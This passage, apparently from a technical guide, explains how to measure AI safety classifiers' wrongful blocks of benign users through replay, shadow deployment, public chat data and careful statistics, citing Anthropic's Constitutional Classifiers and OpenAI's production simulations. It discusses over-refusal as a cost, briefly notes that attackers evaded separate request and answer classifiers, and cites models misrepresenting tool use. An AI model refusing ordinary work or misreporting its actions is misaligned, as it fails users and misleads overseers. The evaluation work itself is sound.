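Gains and losses can also cancel out. A defence that rescued 15 tasks by keeping the agent on track and ruined 35 others would have the same net loss of 20, even though it harmed the users of all 35. And if both runs use a model whose developer has already removed some skills, the tasks it can no longer do will fail in both runs, so the comparison will miss those losses.

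The least certain figure is the loss from delay, which is based on the assumption that 2% of people who would otherwise have finished gave up while waiting. A benchmark can't measure how many people give up, so the team would have to get that number from real users.

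## Replaying production traffic and running a new defence in shadow

To estimate how often a new defence will interrupt ordinary users, a team has to run it on what its users actually send. A test set can't show this, because somebody chose every request and task in it. In a replay, the team runs the new defence on recorded traffic to see what it would have done. In a shadow deployment, the new defence runs on live traffic alongside the old one, and the system records the decisions of the new defence but acts only on those of the old one. Both methods keep the new defence's mistakes from affecting users, so neither can show how users would react to those mistakes.

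### Running a replay

A replay that compares two versions of a classifier has five steps.

1. Sample recent traffic at random from the product that will get the new defence. Requests that the old defence blocked belong in the sample, because otherwise the replay can't show which of them the new one would let through.

2. Remove personal data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a process that automatically strips out account identifiers and other identifying information. It covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Redaction can change a verdict, since an email full of placeholders may look odd to a classifier. The team can check for this by comparing verdicts on a small sample before and after redaction, without letting the original text leave the production system.

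3. Freeze the context. Each defence should see what it would have seen at the time, including the system prompt, earlier turns, files and search results. Web pages change, so the team needs stored copies.

4. Run both defences on every item. The log already holds the old defence's verdicts, but rerunning it tests the replay itself. If the rerun doesn't reproduce the logged verdicts, something in the setup differs from production.

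5. Have people review the requests on which the two defences disagree, in both directions, without telling them which defence flagged what.

It matters that both defences are tested on the same items, because traffic changes from week to week. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in production. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes to system prompts and other settings. Even so, a team that compares last month's flags with this month's could easily mistake a change in traffic for an effect of the new defence.

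Suppose a team replays a million requests and gets these invented results:

| | New defence flags | New defence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old defence flags | 350 | 250 |
| Old defence allows | 150 | 999,250 |

Flags fall from 600 to 500, which looks like a modest improvement. Reviewers then label the 750 requests that at least one defence flagged:

| Which defence flagged the request | Benign | Attack |
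|---|---|---|
| Both | 210 | 140 |
| Old only | 200 | 50 |
| New only | 120 | 30 |

The new defence wrongly blocks 330 requests instead of 410, but it stops only 170 attacks instead of 190. Although wrongful blocks fall by 80 overall, 120 benign requests that used to work would now fail. Those 120 are probably the most useful to read, because they may share a cause that the team can fix before release, such as a file format that only the old defence handled properly.

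To compare the old and new defences, the team only needs to label the 400 disagreements. It needs the other 350 labels to calculate each defence's total false positives. Labelling these cases won't uncover attacks that both defences missed, so the team still needs to run attack tests.

### Replaying verdicts, answers and sessions

A classifier's verdict on recorded text is the easiest thing to replay, because the text already exists and the new classifier can't change it. With the same text, software and settings, the team should get the same verdict the classifier would have given in production.

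In two cases, the team has to run the model as well as the new defence to replay traffic. If the old defence blocked a request before the model replied, the team has to generate an answer before it can test a new classifier that checks answers. Probes measure a particular model's internal activity, so the team has to run the text through that model again, and a new version of the model may produce different scores.

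*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies what can go wrong when a developer replaces the model but keeps the old probe and threshold. The developer there has no new labels but can still run any prompt through the new model. A team in this position can replay the same traffic after every model update and check, without new labels, whether the flag rate has changed.

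It helps to keep old versions of the defence runnable. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents with a false-block rate below 1% in production. Each version of the guardrail is recorded as a configuration change that colleagues review.

Replay is harder when the hardening changes the main model, as refusal training does, because the recorded answers came from the old model and the new one has to write its own. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published work on evaluations built from production conversations, and Williams and colleagues gave a full account in June 2026. They pick user messages at random from de-identified ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next answer, and another model grades it. After release, they repeat the measurement on the new model's real traffic to see how accurate the predictions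 were.

OpenAI tested the technique on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. Over-refusal was not among them, although OpenAI says the technique could apply to any property of a deployed model. A team could measure over-refusal by counting refusals among the new answers to benign requests, but it would have to check the accuracy of its predictions of over-refusal for itself.

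In OpenAI's own tests, half of the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

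Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own recorded conversations and compared the results with what it had actually done. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the production system. Changes in what users asked would have caused an error of at most about 2.5 times. A team planning to replay a new model should therefore replay the current one first, because it can check those results against the current model's known behaviour in production.

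Whole sessions are the hardest to replay. Suppose an agent opened a page of hotel reviews and then booked a room. If a new defence withholds the reviews, the agent might search another site, ask the user or book without reading reviews. The recording contains no results for these actions, so it is of little use after the first changed step. Giving the agent live tools would be unsafe because it might book a second room.

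Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

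A realistic simulated result can still be wrong. If the simulator generates a plausible hotel price, the agent may complete a task that would have failed on the real website. Simulated sessions are probably useful for finding where a defence interrupts an agent, but less useful for judging whether the agent would have recovered.

Chat sessions diverge from the recording too, because a user who gets a refusal won't send the recorded follow-up question. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, but they were counting bad answers, and much of the harm from a wrongful refusal comes later, when the user rewords the question or gives up.

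### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't usually get production traffic, and a new product may not have any. The most common substitute is the public dataset WildChat. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations, and gathered about a million.

When Williams and colleagues based their simulation on WildChat instead of OpenAI's own recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of behaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest.

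About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Almost no defence will block "hello", so these conversations lower the measured false positive rate but barely test the defence. The dataset also has few of the long documents and tool results that injection detectors need to handle.

A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period. It used only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that didn't look like conversation.

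WildChat also contains attacks. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used the dataset's own labels to exclude adversarial conversations, most of them jailbreak attempts. A team measuring false positives should exclude or relabel these. The paper also excluded conversations in which the AI refused immediately, which suited its purpose but would remove much of the relevant data from a study of over-refusal.

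Developers also use WildChat to set thresholds. They score every conversation and pick the threshold that a chosen share of the scores exceed. To flag 0.1% of 100,000 conversations, for example, they set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. This gives different classifiers the same flag rate on the same text, so developers can compare how many attacks each one catches. The classifiers' flag rates in production may still differ.

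### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers show both methods in use. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules that list allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes for each kind.

The 2025 paper gives refusal rates for three systems. The prototype that nobody in the bounty programme fully broke refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version with the same rules, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. A third system, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Free and Pro users.

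Much of the improvement came from specifying more fully what the classifiers should allow. Anthropic greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects, which included cooking chemistry and school laboratory work. It also reset the thresholds to catch the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and it could not exceed 5% on single-turn WildChat conversations.

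An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to show whether the classifiers had raised refusals at all. The increase was larger for chemistry, which the overall figure doesn't show. Anthropic selected 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat and found that the model itself refused 3.6% of them. The classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in ordinary traffic.

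The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, the graduate-level science test, but only 1.50% of those in MMLU, a broader exam-style benchmark. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough to classify the harder chemistry correctly.

The paper's 23.7% figure for extra computing cost is an estimate based on prices. Anthropic took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found that inputs averaged about 19,323 tokens and answers about 607. It then priced the tokens that the classifiers would have to read. Inputs made up about 97% of those tokens, so the overhead depends heavily on how much earlier conversation and attached text accompanies each request. The estimate doesn't directly measure how much longer users would wait.

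Those long inputs also show how much Claude.ai's traffic differed from the short chats in WildChat, which Anthropic had partly used to set its thresholds. This is a good reason to check a threshold on production traffic before relying on it.

### The two-stage system of 2026

Anthropic's 2025 system used separate classifiers to check requests and answers, and attackers learned to make the request and the answer each look harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes the next version, which replaces both classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

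Anthropic split the work into two stages to reduce the compute it needs. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange, then sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Since the first stage can't refuse anything, Anthropic can let it flag many harmless exchanges.

In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of signals that the main model already produces as it writes. It therefore adds almost no computation. During training, Anthropic averages the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word is less likely to trigger it. In use, a running average has a similar effect.

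If the averaged score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Higher scores mean the exchange looks more harmful. Suppose the threshold for refusal is 0, the probe gives a benign chemistry question a score of 2, and the second-stage classifier gives it −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the user gets an answer. If the classifier had given it −2, the final score would have been 0.2 and the system would have refused. The classifier can override the probe, but only if its own score is well below 0.

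The probe and the Haiku classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. With each system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, combining the two stopped more attacks from Anthropic's collection of jailbreaks than either did alone. It also did better than combining two ordinary classifiers. But the probe alone flagged more benign scientific requests, so a low average refusal rate on WildChat doesn't rule out a higher rate among scientists.

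### What the shadow run found

Anthropic ran the final system in shadow on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. If the probe had made the final decision at that threshold, it would have refused the full 5.5%.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, so it includes any real attacks that were flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper doesn't report sorting the flagged queries into harmless and harmful. Even if nearly all the flags were wrong, 0.05% would be a good overall rate.

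The summary also describes the figure as an 87% drop from the original system's rate, which it gives as 0.38%. The paper makes the same comparison, but its table of production refusal rates shows a less dramatic change. The cost column sets the older design at 100, and the third column counts attacks that drew substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
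|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

The first row is Anthropic's later version of the 2025 design. The final system refused about 32% less often than that version, not 87% less, and about 39% more often than the two-stage system without a probe. Its main advantage seems to be that it costs about an eighth as much as that two-stage system while apparently resisting attacks at least as well. The evidence for better resistance is thin, because the last row's rate comes from a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

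The 0.38% is a poor baseline. It was an increase over an unguarded model, measured in conversations and based on only 19 extra refusals, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged. The 2025 system also had looser limits on false positives than the version in the first row, which Anthropic set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so much of the fall from 0.38% may have come from stricter thresholds rather than the two-stage design.

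However, the 87% may understate Anthropic's progress since 2025, because the 0.38% system covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 systems also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The 2025 system with similarly broad rules had a false positive rate of 1.74%. Most of the progress must still have come before the probe, since the older design had already reached 0.073%.

Even the four figures in the table aren't a controlled comparison. According to the paper's appendix, they come from the first week after each system's deployment, so the systems received different traffic. But according to the main text, the last figure comes from the month in shadow. The rise from 0.036% to 0.050% might reflect the probe, a different mix of users or both. Running all four systems in shadow on the same month's traffic would have largely removed this uncertainty.

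The table also shows that refusal rates on WildChat don't reliably predict refusal rates in production. Anthropic set the thresholds for the systems in the first two rows so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but in production one refused at almost twice the rate of the other. Both stayed below 0.1%, but another product's users might trigger a higher refusal rate than the one measured on WildChat.

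### What shadow running adds to a replay

A shadow deployment tests the new defence with the formats, delays and software faults of the real system. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a small example from outside security, a monitor that looks for signs of fabricated text in an AI agent's output, such as repeated boilerplate. On its first production run in shadow, the monitor raised a false alarm that would have recurred every day, because about ten sources legitimately repeated a star-rating field.

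The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no alarms during a planned 26-day shadow period. Their offline tests had included only four harmless cases and had shown no false positives. The lack of alarms in the shadow period is good evidence that the fix worked, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real problem.

Shadow running can also cover traffic that a company isn't allowed to store. If the company's agreements permit it, the system can classify each request as it arrives and keep only the verdict, the time and the type of product. Nobody can review those requests later, but the team will at least notice if one group of customers is flagged much more often than the rest.

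Shadow counts can overstate how often a defence would block users, because the conversation continues after an unenforced flag. If a suspicious-looking file stays in a conversation, the new classifier may flag the next ten turns as well. With the defence switched on, the user might have removed the file or left after the first block. The team should record the first flag in each session separately from the total. If the classifier reads answers as the model writes them, the team should also record where in the answer the first flag occurred, since a live system would have cut the answer off there.

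As in a replay, the team also has to generate any answers that the old defence stopped the model from writing.

### What recorded traffic leaves out

Recorded traffic comes from people who are still using the product. If the old defence kept blocking security researchers, many of them may have left, and the replay will contain too few of their requests. Suppose security work has fallen from 2% of benign traffic to 1%, and a new defence wrongly blocks 5% of security requests and 0.01% of everything else. The replay predicts a false positive rate of about 0.06%. If the new defence is better and researchers come back, returning security work to 2% of benign traffic, the real rate will be about 0.11%. The team might think the defence had got worse, when the rate rose because those researchers had returned.

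Users who stayed may have learned to avoid certain words. A malware analyst whose questions kept getting blocked might now describe every file in vague terms, so the replay would underestimate how often the new defence blocks plainly worded questions. The first message the old defence blocked in each session is useful because it usually shows what the user wanted to write before trying to get around the block.

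People may also use a new model in new ways, such as giving it longer jobs or connecting it to their email, and replaying last month's conversations can't show how the defence will treat this work. Williams and colleagues suggest that using the most recent traffic may reduce errors from changing use, but they warn against assuming that their method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

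These samples exclude some customers entirely. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using its API, Temporary Chats and every conversation with an attached file. Anthropic's sample of 5,000 came only from Free and Pro users. Companies that pay for stricter privacy may well do more security or laboratory work than the average user. If so, these samples would underestimate the harm to them. Leaving out attachments is a particular problem when testing injection defences.

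If the team counts every flag as wrongful, attacks in the sample make the defence look more harmful to legitimate users than it is. Removing every suspicious-looking conversation before the replay would be worse, because wrongly blocked requests often look suspicious too. The team has to keep these conversations in the sample and have people label which ones are attacks.

Very rare failures may not appear in the sample. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. An overall flag rate of 0.05% is a hundred times that limit, but a fault that affects only one unusual file type might be too rare to measure.

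The biggest gap in replay and shadow data is what people do after a block. The old defence's logs offer some clues, such as how many users reworded their request and whether they eventually got an answer. But a new defence may block different people or show them a different message. To find out how many of them would retry, complain or leave, the developer has to let the new defence act on at least some live traffic.

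## Getting reliable numbers when errors are rare

A defence that wrongly blocks 0.05% of benign requests blocks one in every 2,000, so even a large and expensive test may contain only a handful of these errors.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a defence refuses none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Its true refusal rate on prompts like these could still be about 1.2%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

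95% upper bound = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a rate is below 0.05%, a team needs about 6,000 benign items and no errors. If errors do occur, it needs more:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Items needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 21,000 |

Testing only 6,000 items is risky because a good defence will often fail. A defence with a true error rate of 0.02% would fail about 70% of the time by making at least one error. The team should choose the number of items in advance, since adding more whenever an error turns up gives a bad defence extra chances to pass.

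*New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 1.2% is a bound for the wider population, assuming the prompts are a random sample of it. XSTest's prompts aren't typical of real traffic, so it isn't a bound on the refusal rate in production.

### Telling two defences apart

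Suppose one defence flags 0.05% of traffic and another flags 0.06%. If the team tests each on a separate sample, the number of requests it needs in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Each sample therefore needs about 860,000 requests.

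Running both defences on the same requests usually takes far fewer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for paired comparisons. For two classifiers that always return the same verdict on the same text, it reduces to roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

where d is the share of requests on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 0.02% of requests, the team needs about 157,000. If they never flagged the same request, d would be 0.11% and the team would need about 860,000 again, although one set of requests would serve for both.

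Now suppose a team replays a million requests and gets these invented results:

| | New defence flags | New defence allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old defence flags | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Old defence allows | 150 | 999,350 | 999,500 |
| Total | 600 | 999,400 | 1,000,000 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 200 disagreements. If the two defences were equally likely to flag a request, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 100 would fall on each side. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

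z = (150 − 50) / √(150 + 50) ≈ 7.1

A comparison that ignored the pairing would give

z = (600 − 500) / √(600 + 500) ≈ 3.0

Both exceed 1.96, so both are significant at the 5% level, but the paired comparison is much more precise. It puts the increase at 72 to 128 flags per million requests, compared with 35 to 165 for the unpaired comparison.

When disagreements are few, the choice of test can change the conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which seven disagreements went one way and one went the other. The traditional exact test gave a p-value of 0.070, which is not significant, while a version called mid-p gave 0.039. In the 9,595 scenarios they calculated with no real difference, the mid-p test's false alarm rate never exceeded the 5% limit. They advise against ever reporting the exact test because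 it is too conservative.

The same test works on reviewed labels, which matter more than raw flags. In the previous section's replay, reviewers found 200 benign requests that only the old defence flagged and 120 that only the new one flagged. That gives a z of about 4.5, so the improvement for legitimate users was very unlikely to be chance. Only the old defence flagged 50 of the attacks, and only the new one flagged another 30. That gives a z of about 2.2, so the new defence probably stopped fewer attacks.

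### Auditing a sample of flags

To turn a flag rate into an estimate of false positives, people have to review a random sample of the flags. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 10 million requests, or 0.05%. Reviewers examine 400 of the flags and find that 340 are benign. Then

wrongful flags = 0.05% × 340 / 400 = 0.0425% of traffic

The standard error of the 85% is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 81.5% to 88.5% of flags, which is 0.041% to 0.044% of traffic.

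This uses reviewers efficiently, because they would need to label about 5.3 million requests drawn at random from all traffic to get an equally narrow interval.

The interval applies only to the traffic the team counted. To extend it to future traffic, the team also has to allow for chance variation in the flag rate. If the 0.05% flag rate came from only 500 flags in a million requests, the interval would widen to about 0.038–0.047%.

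Flags that reviewers can't classify can add as much uncertainty as sampling error. If reviewers judged 340 of 400 sampled flags benign and couldn't classify 20 of the other 60, the benign share of the sample could be anywhere from 85% to 90%.

### Errors that come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but wrongful blocks tend to cluster within sessions and users. Suppose a team finds 50 wrongful blocks in 100,000 benign requests. If the blocks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the wrongful block rate would be about 0.037–0.066%. If they came from five sessions with ten blocks each, the team has observed only five independent events, and the interval is about 0.016–0.117%.

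Clustering also weakens McNemar's test. If the 200 disagreements in the replay came in runs of ten, one run per session, the test would compare 15 sessions with five, and z would fall from 7.1 to 2.2. A single customer can reverse the result. If one company's automated job caused 120 of the 150 new flags, only 30 new flags would remain among everyone else's requests, against up to 50 that disappeared, so the new defence could have flagged fewer of those requests than the old one.

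Miller gives a formula for standard errors that allows for clustering. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. You can also draw whole users at random from the data, with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead, because differently worded versions of one question aren't independent. Neither method is reliable when only a handful of users have any errors.

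Test sets have clusters too. If a model treated all the prompts in each of XSTest's ten safe categories alike, the 250 prompts would count as only ten independent observations, and a perfect score would give an upper bound on the error rate of about 26% instead of 1.2%. The real bound is between those two figures.

### Models that answer differently each time

A language model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The verdict changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B at the highest temperature, a single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated runs only about 90% of the time.

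Some of these changes were the judge's mistakes. Larsen didn't test benign prompts, but the models were least consistent on borderline requests, so they are probably also inconsistent on harmless requests that are close to borderline.

Running each prompt several times reduces this noise, but it doesn't add new prompts. If a model answers 250 prompts ten times each without a refusal, the upper bound on its refusal rate for those prompts falls to about 0.12%. For the wider population of prompts, the bound remains about 1.2%, because the model might always refuse 1.2% of similar prompts and the test might have missed them all.

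Running each prompt several times gives a more precise refusal rate only if the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt. Suppose a model refuses 5% of the time overall. If 10% of prompts each have a 50% chance of refusal and the rest are never refused, running 250 prompts five times each instead of once cuts the standard error from about 1.4 to 1.05 percentage points. If the model always refuses the same 5% of prompts and never refuses the others, repetition leaves the standard error unchanged.

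Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt, then calculating the standard error across prompts. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, since this changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure.

Averaging works especially well with pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, a difference between two models had to be about 11 percentage points to be significant, compared with 2–4 points when both pairing and averaging were used. Refusals may behave differently from programming errors, so a team should measure the variation in its own data before deciding how many repeats to run.

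### Correcting for an imperfect grader

When a team uses a judge model to find over-refusal, the judge's own mistakes distort the measured rate. Let r be the share of real refusals that the judge catches, and f the share of proper answers that it wrongly calls refusals. Then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and therefore

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The judge in an earlier example caught every refusal but mislabelled 2% of proper answers as refusals. When the true refusal rate was 1%, it measured 2.98%. The formula corrects this to 1%.

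The correction depends on an estimate of f, the share of proper answers that the judge mislabels, and this estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. If people check 500 proper answers and find that the judge mislabeled ten, f could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 3.2%, and the corrected refusal rate from zero to a little over 2%. Checking 10,000 proper answers and finding the same error rate would narrow the range for the corrected rate to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

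*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an interval that includes this uncertainty and shows how to divide human labels between refusals and proper answers after a small pilot. When refusals are rare, most of the labels should go to proper answers, because errors in f affect the result far more than errors in r.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest. If 0.1% of views go to forbidden content and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

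A team that compares two models needs to estimate f, the share of non-refusals that the judge mistakes for refusals, separately for each model. Suppose the hardened model adds more warnings to its answers, and the judge makes this mistake more often as a result. If f is 2% for the old model and 2.5% for the hardened one, over-refusal will seem to have risen by about half a percentage point when it hasn't changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest bias can make the wrong model look better when two models are nearly tied.

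Sometimes a team only needs to show that the refusal rate is below a limit, such as 1%. If the judge flags 95% of refusals (r) and wrongly flags 2% of proper answers (f), a model exactly at that limit would have a measured rate of 2.93%. The pass mark has to be lower than that, because r and f are themselves estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for it. With 100,000 judged answers, plus human labels on 200 refusals and 5,000 proper answers, the pass mark is about 2.6%, which corresponds to a true refusal rate of about 0.64%. A model with a true rate of 0.9% would therefore usually fail, even though it is within the limit. Most of the gap between 0.64% and 1% comes from uncertainty about f, so labelling more proper answers would help much more than judging more traffic.

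### Reviewing more cases near the threshold

Another option is to concentrate human review where the judge is least certain. Suppose a judge scores a million answers to benign requests, and reviewers check 3,000 of them:

| Judge's score | Answers | Reviewed | Refusals found | Estimated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly answered | 980,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the threshold | 15,000 | 600 | 180 | 4,500 |
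| Clearly refused | 5,000 | 400 | 380 | 4,750 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 560 | 9,250 |

The estimated refusal rate is 0.925%, with each group weighted by its share of all answers. Simply dividing 560 by 3,000 would give 18.7%, about 20 times too high.

Although the first row shows zero refusals, by the rule of three that group could still contain up to 1,470. Given that possibility and the sampling error in the other groups, the true rate is probably between 0.87% and 1.13%. A simple random sample of 3,000 answers would have contained about 28 refusals and given a wider interval, roughly 0.6–1.3%.

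The estimate is valid even if the judge's scores are inaccurate, because reviewers sample at random within each group, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains. Inaccurate scores only make the estimate less precise. But a team can't skip the group that looks safe, since a single refusal among those 2,000 answers would have added 490 to the estimated total.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this method. Each item's chance of selection depends on its views and risk score, and the estimate gives more weight to items that were less likely to be selected. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) goes further by adjusting the selection chances as labels come in.

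### The danger of testing many groups

Teams often want a separate error rate for every language, country and subject. Suppose there are 40 groups with 2,000 benign requests each, and the defence wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests in every group. The average group will have one wrongful block, but each group has an 8% chance of three or more, so about three groups will seem to have at least triple the normal rate by chance.

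The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With this correction, a group here would need at least six wrongful blocks to count as a problem. But a group whose true rate was triple the normal one would have six or more only about 8% of the time, so the corrected test would miss most problems of that size.

It is usually better to use the first analysis to identify groups that may have a higher rate of wrongful blocks, then test those groups on new data. In 20,000 new requests from one group, a tripled rate would produce about 30 wrongful blocks instead of 10, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the team already has reason to worry about a group, such as security researchers, it should name that group in advance and collect enough of its requests from the start.

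Software can do much of this arithmetic. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles paired comparisons, clustering and corrections for multiple tests, all with decades-old methods.

### A minimal reporting standard

Readers need at least seven details to interpret a published rate of wrongful blocks. The table gives these details for the invented flag audit and for Anthropic's 0.05% shadow result.

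| Detail | Invented audit | Anthropic's shadow result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Requests | Queries |
| Denominator | All traffic | Production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Sample | 10 million requests, with 400 of 5,000 flags reviewed | Number of queries not stated |
| Period | 1–30 September 2026 | 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| Interval | 0.041–0.044% | None |
| Grader | Two security specialists, with a third to settle disagreements | No review of flags reported |
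| Threshold | Score above 0.8 | Not stated for the final decision |

The sample entry should also give the number of users or sessions, so that readers can judge how much clustering might matter.

Anthropic's final design refused 0.050% of traffic, and its two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. How much anyone can conclude from this difference depends on the sample size, which is missing. If each figure came from 100,000 queries, the difference would be 50 refusals against 36, which could easily be chance (z ≈ 1.5). If each came from 10 million, chance could not plausibly explain it (z ≈ 15), though differences in the traffic the two systems received still could.

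## Finding which users are blocked most

Suppose a defence wrongly blocks 0.05% of all benign requests, and 1% of users make nine tenths of the requests it wrongly blocks. If everyone uses the service equally, the defence blocks that 1% of users at a rate of

0.9 × 0.05% / 0.01 = 4.5%

and everyone else at a rate of about 0.005%. One of the unlucky 1% who sends 20 requests a day has about a 60% chance of at least one wrongful block each day, if errors are independent. Anyone else sending as many would wait almost three years, on average, for the first one.

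Even when a defence treats everyone alike, some users will have more wrongful blocks than others by chance. If every user sent 100 requests in a month, each with the same 0.05% risk of being wrongly blocked, most users would have no wrongful blocks, and the 1% with the most would have about 22% of the total. A team should therefore identify heavily blocked users from one month's data and measure their rate of wrongful blocks in the next month, or define its groups before looking at the results.

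Two defences with the same average refusal rate can block different users. For example, Anthropic's linear probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than its ordinary classifiers did, although each was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, and the gap could be large. If science made up 2% of chat, a classifier that flagged 5% of scientific requests and nothing else would refuse 0.1% overall, the same as one that flagged 0.1% of requests on every subject. The second-stage classifier may spare many scientists from refusals, but the 0.05% flag rate from the shadow run has no breakdown by subject.

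### Security staff, biologists and clinicians

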